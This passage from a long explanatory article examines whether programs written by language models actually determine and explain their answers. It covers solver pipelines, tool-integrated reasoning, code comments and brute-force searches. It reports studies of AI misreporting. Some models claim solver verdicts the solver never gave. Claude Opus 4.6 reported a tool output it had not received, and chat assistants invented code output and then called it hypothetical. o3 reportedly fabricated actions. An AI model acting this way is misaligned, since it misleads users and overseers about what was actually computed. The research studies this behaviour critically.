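| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

All five models did better without the solver. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unstated assumptions. Where the formulas lacked a connecting step, the solver returned "neither", while the model supplied the step itself and often matched the label.

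That is probably part of the explanation, but they did not measure it separately, and broken code accounts for much of the gap. Without the cases that gave no usable result, the solver's disadvantage shrinks to roughly 5 points for DeepSeek and 1 point for GPT-OSS, and disappears for Llama. It stays large for Qwen and Claude, although the study's breakdown of Claude's errors doesn't match its overall scores. Under the strict labels, answers that rely on assumptions also count as errors. When the models judged the clauses directly, without formulas, their most common mistake was to call a statement entailed when the clause didn't settle it.

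The more troubling result is that the models often reported that a clause entailed or contradicted a statement when running the solver on their formulas gave "neither". The prompt had asked them to reach their verdict by running the solver. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, and its rate ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen, or 28.6 percent for Qwen without the unusable cases. A reader who sees formulas followed by a verdict will assume that the verdict came from the formulas.

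Writing the assumptions down has its own risks. The models were prompted to state a contract's background assumptions as explicit formulas. For a clause that only requires each party to return materials on request, one translation added permissions, further return obligations and terms that outlast the agreement, none of which were in the clause.

### Programs that call a model

In all these cases the premise appears somewhere in the code, but a program that calls a language model can leave it out. In *Chain of Code*, a language model simulates the lines Python cannot run, using the original question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables.

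In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many fruits there are among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The program calls `is_fruit` on each object and adds up the quantities of those that are fruits. It prints 7, so the model must have classified the pepper as not a fruit. Botanically, a pepper is a fruit, which would make the answer 8. The program has no line about peppers, and its loop and addition are correct either way.

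Much of the accuracy depended on such calls. On 23 difficult reasoning tasks, an older OpenAI model reached 84 percent accuracy when Python ran some lines and the model simulated others. It reached 48 percent with Python alone, because most of the programs about language could not run.

Nothing limits how much one call can contain. A model could answer the question about the pear with `answer = would_sink("pear", "water")`, or the loan application with `answer = should_approve(applicant)`. The second looks like a program, but the whole judgement happens inside the call. Since the model that simulates the line can read the original question, anything in that question can affect the result, including the applicant's address. *Chain of Code* records the value that each simulated line produced, so a reader of the log can see that the pepper did not count, but not why.

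### Whether a cue would leave a sign

As in the loan example, something in the prompt, such as a neighbourhood, could change a number in the program without being mentioned in the program. The cue test from 2023 could detect this. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) still uses it on chains of thought. To apply it to programs, a researcher could ask the model about the pear with and without saying that a professor thinks it sinks, then check whether the density in the program rises above 1 and whether any comment mentions the professor. No one seems to have published such a test on programs written to answer single questions.

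There is reason to expect that a biased prompt would affect the facts and rules a model writes into a program. In an example from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, but when the prompt was biased towards another option, it reasoned that oil breaks down and increases them. In a program, that changed claim would be one line of Datalog. Breaking a question into parts may help somewhat. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested several prompting methods with suggested answers. Having the model answer subquestions separately reduced the suggestion's influence but did not remove it. A model that writes a whole program in one go has the suggestion in its context for every line.

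The nearest evidence comes from data analysis, where agents write long programs to test a hypothesis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 such analyses with four models and three datasets, and varied how the prompt described the hypothesis. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the prompt that called it implausible and the one that openly encouraged fishing for support. A second model read the full record of each analysis and rejected those it judged unsound, including more than half of those with instructions to seek support. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, so some programs steered by the instructions still passed a careful review.

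Those were open instructions, whereas a cue is more like a passing remark. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between calling the hypothesis plausible and calling it implausible. Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents a stronger nudge, telling them that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy. Only one of Claude Code's 20 runs explicitly mentioned the belief. The agents' choices of method shifted somewhat, with Claude Code including more countries, but the average estimates barely moved. The belief mostly went unmentioned, but it also had no measurable effect on the result, and the cue test scores only cases where the answer changes.

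This reassurance doesn't extend to the loan program, because the loan decision depends on one number, while a regression on survey data involves dozens of choices, many of which hardly affect the estimate. Even in data analysis a single choice can matter, and a reader may not know where to look. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analytic ideas that Bertran and colleagues recovered did not fit their checklist of known choices, and in one example a choice outside the list changed the conclusion. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) therefore proposes a check that doesn't depend on reading the code. The check reruns the agent on many smaller samples of the data and estimates how much more likely the agent is to pick an analysis when the result looks favourable.

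### Premises that a reader can dispute

Defenders of the method have a good reply to much of this, which is that readers can inspect the premises. An executor uses only what the program contains, so as long as no line calls a model, a reader can see everything the computation assumed. A chain of thought, by contrast, can omit a step that the model used. A reader can challenge the 0.6 by putting a pear in a bowl of water, and someone who knew the conclusion would quickly reject most of the axioms that GPT-5 added. Even the solver's "neither" verdicts on contracts are useful, because they can alert a lawyer that something is missing.

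Lyu and colleagues designed their comments partly for this purpose. In 49 of the 100 errors on grade-school problems, the mistake was already in one of the plain-English subquestions, and they argue that a user who can't read code could fix it by editing or deleting that subquestion. They left testing this with users for later.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to make the reading easier, though they have not built it. When the solver returns "neither", it could search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict, and a contract lawyer could accept or reject those. The lawyer wouldn't have to list every background assumption in advance or check every formula. For the clause about confidential information, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

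The reply is strongest for facts and rules, which a reader can check against the world or the source text, and weaker for a choice between interpretations. Ana can object to the discount line only if she realizes that the sign has a second meaning, and nothing in the program that gives her 74 pounds suggests this.

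## Models that read the program's output and then write their own answer

Ana can usefully dispute the discount line only if that line decides how much change the system tells her to expect. The line did decide this in the one-way pipelines of 2022 and 2023. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model reads the program's output and then writes the answer itself, so the line may not decide what Ana is told.

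Suppose the model leaves the discount out of its code and the interpreter prints 32. If the model has already worked out 74 in its reasoning, it can still give Ana that answer, which is correct but didn't come from the program shown with it. The model can also write correct code that prints 74, but give her 32 because its reasoning missed the discount.

### The loop in symbols

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, write the loop in a notation that is easy to compare with the two equations for the one-way pipeline. As before, *M* is the model, *E* the executor, *Q* the question and *A* the answer. In round *t*, the model writes some reasoning *r*ₜ and a program *c*ₜ, and the executor returns an output *o*ₜ. *H*ₜ is the record of everything written and returned up to that point. Slightly simplified, the loop is:

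(*r*ₜ, *c*ₜ) = *M*(*Q*, *H*ₜ₋₁)

*o*ₜ = *E*(*c*ₜ)

*A* = *M*(*Q*, *H*ₙ), after the last round *n*

Each output *o* still depends only on the program that produced it, so the guarantee still holds for *o*. It no longer holds for the answer *A*. The last line used to be *A* = *E*(*C*), which didn't include the question *Q*, but now *Q* and the model's own reasoning can both affect *A* without going through a program.

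Correcting the program may therefore have no effect on the answer. Ana can change the discount in the code and have the system continue from there, but the model can still write 74.

Developers accept this because a model that reads the program's output can catch mistakes in it, such as giving Ana more change than she paid. Some developers also tell the model to use its discretion. The instructions for SimpleTIR, one of the systems Xu and colleagues tested, call the result of running code "only auxiliary, you can choose to believe or not believe it."

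### When the output and the reasoning disagree

Xu and colleagues studied openly available models that other researchers had trained to use Python while solving mathematics problems. They had a language model audit more than 32,000 cases, giving it the question, a reference solution and the full response for each. The auditing model labelled whether the reasoning contradicted the program's output and, if so, which of the two the studied model followed.

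Between 40 and 60 percent of the wrong answers contained such a contradiction. In over half of those cases, the model kept the result of its own reasoning.

In one example, the task is to find *a*², where *a* is the smallest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The squared distance from the origin to a point on the curve is *x*² + (*x*²/2 − 9)². With *u* = *x*², this becomes *u*²/4 − 8*u* + 81, which has a minimum of 17 at *u* = 16. The model's program returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its reasoning, and it answered 18.

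When a model doesn't use correct program output and answers wrongly, Xu and colleagues call the failure "Tool Ignored." It made up at least 15 percent of the errors for each of four models on each of four datasets. For each wrong answer, the auditing model had to judge whether the code had returned a correct result, but not why the answer differed. The category could therefore also include cases where a model read the output properly and then made an unrelated mistake.

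The audit's main figures also describe wrong answers, where contradictions are probably more common than in correct ones, so they don't give the share of all answers that depart from the program's output. But they show that a model can see the interpreter return the right number and still give a different answer.

Always accepting the output would not fix this, because programs are often wrong too. When the code for Ana's order leaves out the discount, the model *should* override the 32. What it needs is some way to tell good code from bad, and Xu and colleagues take theirs from the probabilities the model computes while writing the code. At each position in the program, they record the probability of the likeliest token. If these are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the confidence score is their geometric mean:

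confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A toy program of three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90 scores about 0.959, just below the threshold of 0.96 that the researchers chose. In a program of realistic length, a single uncertain token would lower the score much less.

When the score reaches the threshold, the software adds a first-person sentence to the model's text, stating that the model has great confidence in the code and "should believe the code execution result." When the score is lower, the software instead adds a sentence suggesting improving the code or rethinking the approach. The model then continues writing from there, with no further training.

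Average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points for the eight models tested. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7 to 69.2 percent. Some of the averages depend heavily on one dataset. SimpleTIR-7B gained 5 points overall, but about two thirds of that came from the Minerva set, where its accuracy rose from 30.1 to 46.7 percent. It gained only 1.1 points on MATH-500.

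The researchers also varied the threshold. Accuracy fell significantly when they set it so low that the model was always told to accept the program's output, which confirms that the model had sometimes been right to override it. Thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well.

The method makes answers more accurate, but the program still doesn't determine the answer. The score measures how predictable the code was to the model that wrote it, so code that applies the discount only from the tenth ticket on could score the same as code that discounts the whole order. The added sentence makes the model more likely to adopt the program's output, but even with this sentence, Xu and colleagues still found cases in which the model ignored a correct output. They tested no closed commercial models and none larger than 32 billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different in the products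 most people use.

### A tool result that changed in the retelling

In the curve example, the reader can compare the program's output with the model's answer. A user who sees only the reply must rely on the model to report what the program printed, and that report can be wrong.

When a tool returned an inaccurate or surprising result, Claude Opus 4.6 typically reported the expected result as if the tool had produced it. Anthropic found this while testing the model, which it released in February 2026 and has since replaced. In one test, the researchers gave the model a mathematics problem and a tool that returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

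The researchers then traced which internal features of the network had contributed to that number. They found two competing influences, one from the tool's result, which favoured a number ending in 92, and one from the question. The network had already computed 491 while reading the description of the program, before it called the tool, and its answer followed this earlier result.

That is the direct path from *Q* to *A*, observed inside a model. The evidence comes from a single traced episode in which the researchers had rigged the tool to give a wrong result, but it is unusually direct, because most studies have to infer the path from answers alone.

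Anthropic concluded that the substitution was not an attempt to deceive. However, features associated with deception became active just after the model wrote the false report, and other probes gave consistent results, so the researchers think the model represented the report as misleading once it had written it.

The user in this case gets the right number, 491, but will think that a calculation outside the model confirmed it, when that calculation gave a different result. They also won't learn that the tool is broken, which could matter a lot for the next question.

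### Editing the last step before the answer

Someone with the full record can see when a model overrides the program, because its answer differs from the program's output. When the two agree, it takes an intervention to tell whether the model used the output or would have given the same answer without it.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) built a test for a closely related situation. They chose tasks in which the model first writes an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, and a fixed rule then determines the answer from it. If the researchers edit the structure, the rule gives exactly one new answer, and they can check whether the model's answer matches.

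The experiments used four benchmarks. In RiceChem, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight checklist items true or false, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In AVeriTeC, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and those answers determine whether the verdict is "supported" or "refuted". In TabFact, it writes a formal query to check a statement against a table. In CRUXEval, it traces a short Python function line by line and then states what the function returns.

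In one of their illustrations, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. Given an input of 3, a model writes a trace in which `y` is 4 and answers 8. The researchers then change `y` to 7 in the trace, leave the function and the input unchanged, and have the model finish again. The model will answer 14 if it relies on the trace, or 8 again if it works from the function.

The researchers computed two scores for each of 12 models. The first is the percentage of cases in which the model's original answer followed from its own structure. The second is the percentage in which the original answer followed from that structure and the new answer also followed from the edited one. The difference between the scores is the percentage of cases in which only the original answer followed from its structure. The table gives both scores for five of the models on two of the benchmarks.

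| Model | Grading: before the edit | Grading: before and after | Code traces: before the edit | Code traces: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 44 | 17 | 26 | 13 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 63 | 52 | 55 | 30 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 85 | 75 | 66 | 24 |
| Qwen 3, 235 billion | 83 | 70 | 74 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 70 | 64 | 60 | 43 |

Averaged over the models, the drop was around 18 to 23 points on three of the four benchmarks. It was smaller on TabFact, but there was less room for a drop because, on average, fewer than a third of the answers had followed from the model's own query to begin with.

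On the grading benchmark in the table, where it is hard to get the right grade without adding up the checklist items, the larger models mostly kept to the checklist. On the code-trace benchmark, the largest Qwen model had the best score before the edit and one of the worst after it. It could presumably work out the result of such a short function without a trace, so the trace made little difference to its answer. Lanham and colleagues had found a similar pattern in chains of thought.

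Unclear instructions don't fully explain why models fail to follow a wrong trace. A model could reasonably answer 8, because the function is still in the prompt and gives 4 for `y`, so the edited trace is wrong. Somov and colleagues therefore told two models that someone might have altered the structure and that they should follow it if it conflicted with the rest of the prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the second score from 52 to 62 percent on grading but left it at 30 percent on code traces. The strongest wording lowered it from 31 to 21 percent on fact-checking.

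The objection also has less force for edits that correct a mistake. When the researchers replaced a structure the model had got wrong with the right one, models followed the correction less often than they followed edits that introduced an error. This is the opposite of what a teacher needs when fixing an item in the checklist to get a better grade.

Next, the researchers had the model pass its checklist to an outside tool instead of stating the grade itself. The tool counted the items, and its result became the answer. Across eight models, the drop after an edit shrank to less than 3 points in most cases. The exceptions were mainly small models. On grading, the drop was still 26 points for the smallest Gemma model and 18 for the smaller Falcon model. Both seem to have had trouble writing the checklist in the form the tool required.

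Somov and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. Some models had probably tried to follow the edited structure but got the final step wrong, for instance by miscounting the items, and the tool does that step correctly. On code traces, the stronger models had more likely been skipping the trace, which they could no longer do once the tool needed it as input.

With the tool in place, however, the model only has to copy the edited structure into a request, and the tool produces the grade, as in the one-way pipeline. This is not evidence that access to a tool makes models rely on their intermediate steps. If the tool's result had gone back to the model and the model had written the grade, the direct path would have been open again.

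All 12 models have publicly available weights, and several were already old in 2026. The researchers also switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so the results provide little evidence about models that write a long trace before answering. The edited text was presented as the model's own writing, and a model might rely on an interpreter's output more than on its own text, or less.

### Corrupting what the tool returns

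Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, did interfere with the tool's output. They studied six models that answer questions about large, detailed images and can obtain an enlarged crop of any region. Five do this through a fixed command, while the sixth, Thyme, writes Python code to crop the image.

Their diagram of the process shows three paths to the answer. One runs directly from the question, and another is the intended path through the crop. In the third, the act of requesting a crop changes the answer, whatever the crop shows. For example, a model might settle more firmly on its first guess because it has "checked".

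The researchers replaced every crop a model requested with one of the same shape from a random place in the same image, to isolate the effect of the crop's content. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details, and the average number of crops each model requested per question.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, real crops | Correct, random crops | Requests, real crops | Requests, random crops |
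|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |

The other columns show why the accuracy columns should not be used to rank the models by how much they depend on their tools. Such a ranking would wrongly suggest that DeepEyes and Thyme ignore their tools and that Mini-o3 depends on its tool almost completely.

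Thyme requested about one crop for every ten questions, so most questions had no crop to corrupt. Its steady score therefore doesn't show how it uses the crops it gets.

DeepEyes requested a crop of the image on nearly every question, but good evidence suggests that it usually didn't use the crop. In one run, the question was what a glove is made of, and the researchers returned random noise instead of the crop. Before the request, the model had written that the glove looked like rubber. After receiving the noise, it wrote that the glove was blue, with "a smooth, pliable texture", as if describing the enlarged picture, and answered rubber.

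But an unchanged answer can also mean that the model didn't need the crop for that question. To check this, Wang and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to each option just before and just after a request. In 37 percent of DeepEyes's requests, the right option already led its nearest rival by more than 95 percentage points, so no crop could have added much. Over all requests, that lead grew by an average of 41 points after a real crop and 36 points after a random one. The content of the crop therefore added only about 5 points on average, though 13 percent of requests had a substantial effect.

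Mini-o3's collapse is just as easy to misread. The model often flagged a crop as wrong. On the glove question, it wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove and tried a different region, but that crop and the next were also random. The researchers allowed 12 requests, and Mini-o3 reached that limit in 84.8 percent of cases. They gave no credit for a question if a model kept making requests past the limit without answering.

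So the researchers repeated the test and made the models answer when they reached the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered from 30.4 to 73.0 percent, which means most of its apparent dependence on the crops had come from unfinished runs. Mini-o3 recovered only to 36.6 percent.

That is still far below its score with real crops, and also far below the 82.3 percent it reached with no tool. If the random crops had only deprived the model of useful evidence, its accuracy should have fallen to roughly what it could manage from the full image. The dozen irrelevant pictures seem to have lowered its accuracy in some other way too. The test shows that the returned images can change Mini-o3's answers, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the real images contribute in an ordinary run.

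Wang and colleagues estimate that this contribution is modest. They sorted the runs on V\* by whether any crop had helped and whether the model had stopped cropping at a sensible point. Both were true of 45 percent of Mini-o3's runs, 21 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 8 percent of DeepEyes's. Most of the accuracy gained from the tools came from these runs.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to arithmetic, because the model has to interpret a cropped image but can simply copy a number. The test has the same difficulties in both cases, though. Suppose a researcher intercepts the 74 that Ana's program prints and sends the model 61 instead. If the model still answers 74, it may ignore outputs in general, or this question may just have been easy for it. If it answers 61, it will follow an output that conflicts with its own reasoning. But in the original run, its reasoning and the output both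 gave 74, and either would have been enough to produce that answer, so the test doesn't show which one did.

### Output from code that never ran

A model can also skip the interpreter and write the output itself, so that *o*ₜ = *E*(*c*ₜ) becomes *o*ₜ = *M*(*Q*, *H*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ, *c*ₜ). The reader still sees a program followed by a line presented as its result.

Language models can make up a program's output because the documents they learn from often show code with its output underneath. When the code is run, software stops the model at the end of each program and inserts the real output. Without that software, the model can go on to write a plausible result itself.

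In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) found this in real conversations. They screened 11,429 chats involving Python code from 2023 and 2024, all with a free assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could not run code. In 84 of the chats, the user asked it to run a program or to give the exact output of running one.

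One user asked for the result of some code, and the assistant replied, "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code", followed by plausible output. Another user pasted in a table and asked for correlations. The assistant wrote a program to compute them, then listed the coefficients and significance levels it said the program would produce.

A third user gave the assistant eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The assistant wrote a script to try every combination and added a block headed "Output" with two solutions: 30 + 105 + 248 + 6 and 248 + 101 + 26 + 14. Both add up to 389, so a reader who checked the addition would have found nothing wrong. But neither 6 nor 14 was among the user's numbers, and the script could only have returned numbers from the list.

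It is particularly clear that a model has invented a program's output when that output is supposed to be random. In a chess-like game, a user told the assistant to call a random function to decide a rook's moves, and the assistant reported that the function had returned 3. When the user later asked whether a real function had produced the numbers, the assistant replied that they were "purely hypothetical examples".

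In 35.7 percent of the 84 chats, the assistant said at some point that it couldn't do something of this kind. It didn't necessarily invent output in all the others. O'Brien and colleagues searched for set phrases, which misses vaguer statements, and some users asked about simple teaching examples, whose output a model can often predict correctly. The study therefore doesn't show how often the assistant invented output, and both models are long out of date.

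Later models have done it too. According to a technical report that O'Brien and colleagues quote, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defends the fabrications when a user challenges them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a 2026 summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier Claude models frequently wrote out both a request to a tool and the tool's reply, as if a command line or a database had responded. Mythos Preview instead stated that it didn't have the tool and offered an alternative. On a test of how models respond when they lack a capability, it responded appropriately in 84.8 percent of cases, compared with 61.8 percent for the best earlier model.

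Invented output undermines the program as an explanation more than ignored output does. When a model overrides a real result, the result is still in the record, and anyone who compares it with the answer will find the conflict. Invented output matches the answer because the same model wrote both. A user who has the program can check the output by running it. In O'Brien and colleagues' collection, one user asked how many parameters a neural network had, and the assistant answered 7,155,072. The user ran the counting script that the assistant had supplied and got 6,565,536. When the user asked why the two numbers were different, the assistant conceded that "Manual calculations are prone to human error".

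## What a reader learns from a program that did produce the answer

Suppose the model writes a program that computes the answer, Python runs it, and Ana gets the 74 it prints. She can trace every operation that led to her answer. But some of what she reads in the program played no part in the run. The code that did run may contain a wrong rule, or may reach the right number without showing why it is right.

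### Comments and names

Ana will probably read the comments first because they are in English, but Python ignores them. To test how comments affect accuracy, Lyu and colleagues removed some or all of the comments from the example programs in the prompt. The table gives Codex's percentage of correct answers.

| Comments in the example programs | GSM8K | Date Understanding | SayCan | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
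| Full comments | 72.3 | 81.6 | 89.3 | 58.9 |
| Subquestions without their supporting quotations | 75.4 | 83.0 | not tested | 51.8 |
| One introductory line only | 73.5 | 80.2 | not tested | 39.6 |
| None | 72.8 | 79.7 | 90.3 | 9.3 |

Removing the comments made almost no difference on three of the datasets, but accuracy fell sharply on CLUTRR. CLUTRR programs use a small notation for family relations that Lyu and colleagues invented, so Codex had little besides the comments to guide it when writing in that notation. A single line telling the model to answer subquestions in code raised accuracy by 30 points.

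Comments can therefore affect which program the model writes, but not how it runs. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talking to Itself While Coding* by giving four small models the opening comments that a stronger model had written for the same programming problem. When the stronger model's own solution was right, its comments raised the share of problems the small models solved by 17.2 percentage points on average. The gain disappeared when the researchers changed one key step in each block of comments so that the block described a solution that would fail. For example, Qwen3-8B solved 53.6 percent of one set of problems without the comments, 70.8 percent with them and 48.2 percent with the altered version.

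A comment that gives Ana's discount threshold as twenty tickets has no effect when the program runs, but it could have led the model to write `tickets >= 20` in the next line. Ana can't tell from the finished program which comments influenced the code in this way.

Estimates of how often comments mislead vary widely. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024), three models wrote comments for existing Java methods, and a researcher checked all 540 by hand. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement. One model wrote that a method raises an error when a certain number isn't positive, although the code returns a "not a number" value instead. Pan, Sun and colleagues studied comments that 13 newer models wrote on their own code, and classified between 0.0 and 0.7 percent of the lines as misleading.

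The two figures measure different things. Kang and colleagues counted a whole comment as inaccurate if any statement in it was false, and their models described other people's code, often without seeing the other methods it relied on. The later study counted single lines, which a language model classified. When the researchers compared that model's labels with a person's on 100 pieces of code, misleading comments turned up only twice, too few to show whether the model can recognise them. A model probably does describe code it has just written more accurately than other people's code, but the very low figure needs a better check before anyone relies on it.

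A variable name like `minimum_income` works as a two-word comment for the reader, and Python doesn't check its meaning either. The model seems to need meaningful names, but not particular ones. When Lyu and colleagues changed the names in their example programs, accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 72.3 to 70.3 percent, whereas using single letters had lowered Codex's accuracy by more than ten points in the earlier experiments.

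### Right answers from wrong programs

Suppose the model writes `if tickets > 10` in Ana's program where the offer calls for `>=`. She buys 14 tickets, so the program still prints the correct answer, 74. For someone buying exactly ten, it would print 80, when the right change is 110 pounds. The program did produce Ana's answer, but reading it would give her a false idea of how the offer works.

Reasoning in prose has the same problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts right answers with faulty reasoning into types. In one type, the mistake doesn't change the answer. For example, a solution finds that *x* is −5 when it is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value.

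Lyu and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens with programs. For each of four kinds of question, they took 100 chains of comments and code that had led to right answers, and asked at least three people to judge whether each chain was correct. The 100 chains for questions that require several facts came equally from Sports Understanding, Date Understanding and StrategyQA. Most of the judges were paid crowd workers with programming experience. The researchers couldn't find any such workers for the kitchen robot's planning language, so they judged those chains themselves.

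| Questions | Chains judged fully correct (percent) |
|---|---|
| Sports Understanding | 100.0 |
| SayCan (kitchen robot) | 94.0 |
| Mathematical word problems | 92.0 |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 88.0 |
| Date Understanding | 87.9 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 66.7 |

StrategyQA is the outlier partly because its questions have only two possible answers, so a bad chain often reaches the right one by luck. That is how the system correctly answered the question about Karachi and Alexander the Great despite its false statement about Pakistan. Nearly all the faults the judges found in this set were in the English part of the chain, where the model writes down the facts it recalls.

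The judges made mistakes too. Lyu and colleagues rechecked the rejected chains in the three lowest-scoring sets and found that 8.3 percent were fine for StrategyQA, 41.7 percent for Date Understanding and all of them for CLUTRR. Some judges wrongly thought the code misused a Python library for dates, or objected that there was a better way to get the answer. In CLUTRR the mistakes came from a real ambiguity, since the grandmother of someone's child may be that person's mother or mother-in-law. With these corrections, the figure rises to about 93 percent for Date Understanding and 100 percent for CLUTRR, but stays below 70 percent for StrategyQA.

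These corrections cover only good chains that the judges rejected. Lyu and colleagues do not report how many bad chains the judges accepted, which may well be the more common mistake.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to expect this. In the study, 86 Python programmers judged assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for short functions. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's output. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing. They were equally confident either way, and more experienced programmers did no better.

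The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The incorrect assertion looks reasonable and fails only when the first list contains duplicates. Ten percent of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

Programmers who read an accurate comment did no better than those who read none. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, they were right 54.3 percent of the time, significantly less often than with an accurate comment, and they were more confident than with no comment. In Ana's program, "apply the group discount" would be such a comment, because it is true but leaves out the threshold, which is where the mistake is.

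An assertion puts a lot of logic in one line, so readers may do better with a program that goes step by step. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students look for mistakes in solutions to grade-school problems. Students who stepped through pseudo-code identified the faulty step 80.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.1 percent for those who read plain text. But another group, who stepped through ordinary prose with the key numbers in colour, identified it 79.3 percent of the time. The benefit therefore seems to come from the stepping and colouring, and there is no good evidence that code itself is easier to check. The students also had an easier task than most readers of programs, because nine of the ten solutions each of them saw contained a mistake.

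Running the program also removes the mistakes that are easiest to spot. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, examined grade-school problems that LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, had solved in prose. In 67.1 percent of the wrong solutions, every equation was true. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result to get 82 dollars instead of 18. An automatic checker that looked for signs such as false equations and unused numbers flagged only 12 percent of the solutions that carried out a wrong plan correctly. It flagged a larger share of the correct solutions, 18.3 percent.

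When Python does the arithmetic, false equations disappear, and most of the remaining mistakes are of this second kind. To find them, a reader has to compare the program with the question line by line, as if solving the problem again. Hegde tried a quicker check that needs no answer key. It turns the solution into a program, changes one number in the question, and tests whether the program's output matches the model's answer to the changed question. Of the solutions that passed, 60.6 percent were correct, compared with 31.6 percent of all solutions, but the check also rejected 45.5 percent of the correct ones.

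### Computing an answer and showing why it is right

Each line of Ana's program corresponds to a reason she could give the ticket office, so once she accepts the lines, she can justify the 74 pounds. Many programs lack this property, including those that search for an answer.

One competition problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. A model with a Python interpreter might write:

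```python
from itertools import permutations

answer = []
for n in range(1, 1001):
    six = range(n, n + 6)
    if any(a*b + c*d == e*f for a, b, c, d, e, f in permutations(six)):
        answer.append(n)
```

The program tries every arrangement for every starting number up to 1,000 and finds three that work: 1, 2 and 6. The last gives the set from 6 to 11, where 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. Nothing in the program is hard-coded, and its output is the correct answer. Anyone can check that the three sets work, but the problem asks for *all* such sets, and the program gives no reason to think that none start above 1,000.

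A proof supplies that reason in a few lines. If the smallest number is *n*, the product of the third pair is at most (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5), which is *n*² + 9*n* + 20. The other two products are smallest in total when they use the four smallest numbers and pair the lowest with the highest. That gives *n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), or 2*n*² + 6*n* + 2. The two sides can be equal only if

2*n*² + 6*n* + 2 ≤ *n*² + 9*n* + 20

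which simplifies to (*n* − 6)(*n* + 3) ≤ 0, so *n* can't be more than 6. The proof also shows why the solutions run out: two products together grow about twice as fast as one. With this bound, the search becomes part of a complete solution, because it only has to cover the starting numbers from 1 to 6. The other 994 rounds of the loop were unnecessary, and without the inequality no number of extra rounds would have been enough.

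*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) reports that Gemini-2.5-Flash began this problem with algebra and found the set starting at 6. The model then switched to a script, which found all three sets. It wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions."

They collected 1,679 competition problems for which code is useful but not enough, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter. The models wrote their own final answers, so the setup is looser than Ana's. When the answers were right, GPT-5 compared the two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic. The figures in the table are percentages.

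| Model | Correct, no interpreter | Correct, interpreter | Judge preferred no interpreter | Judge preferred interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
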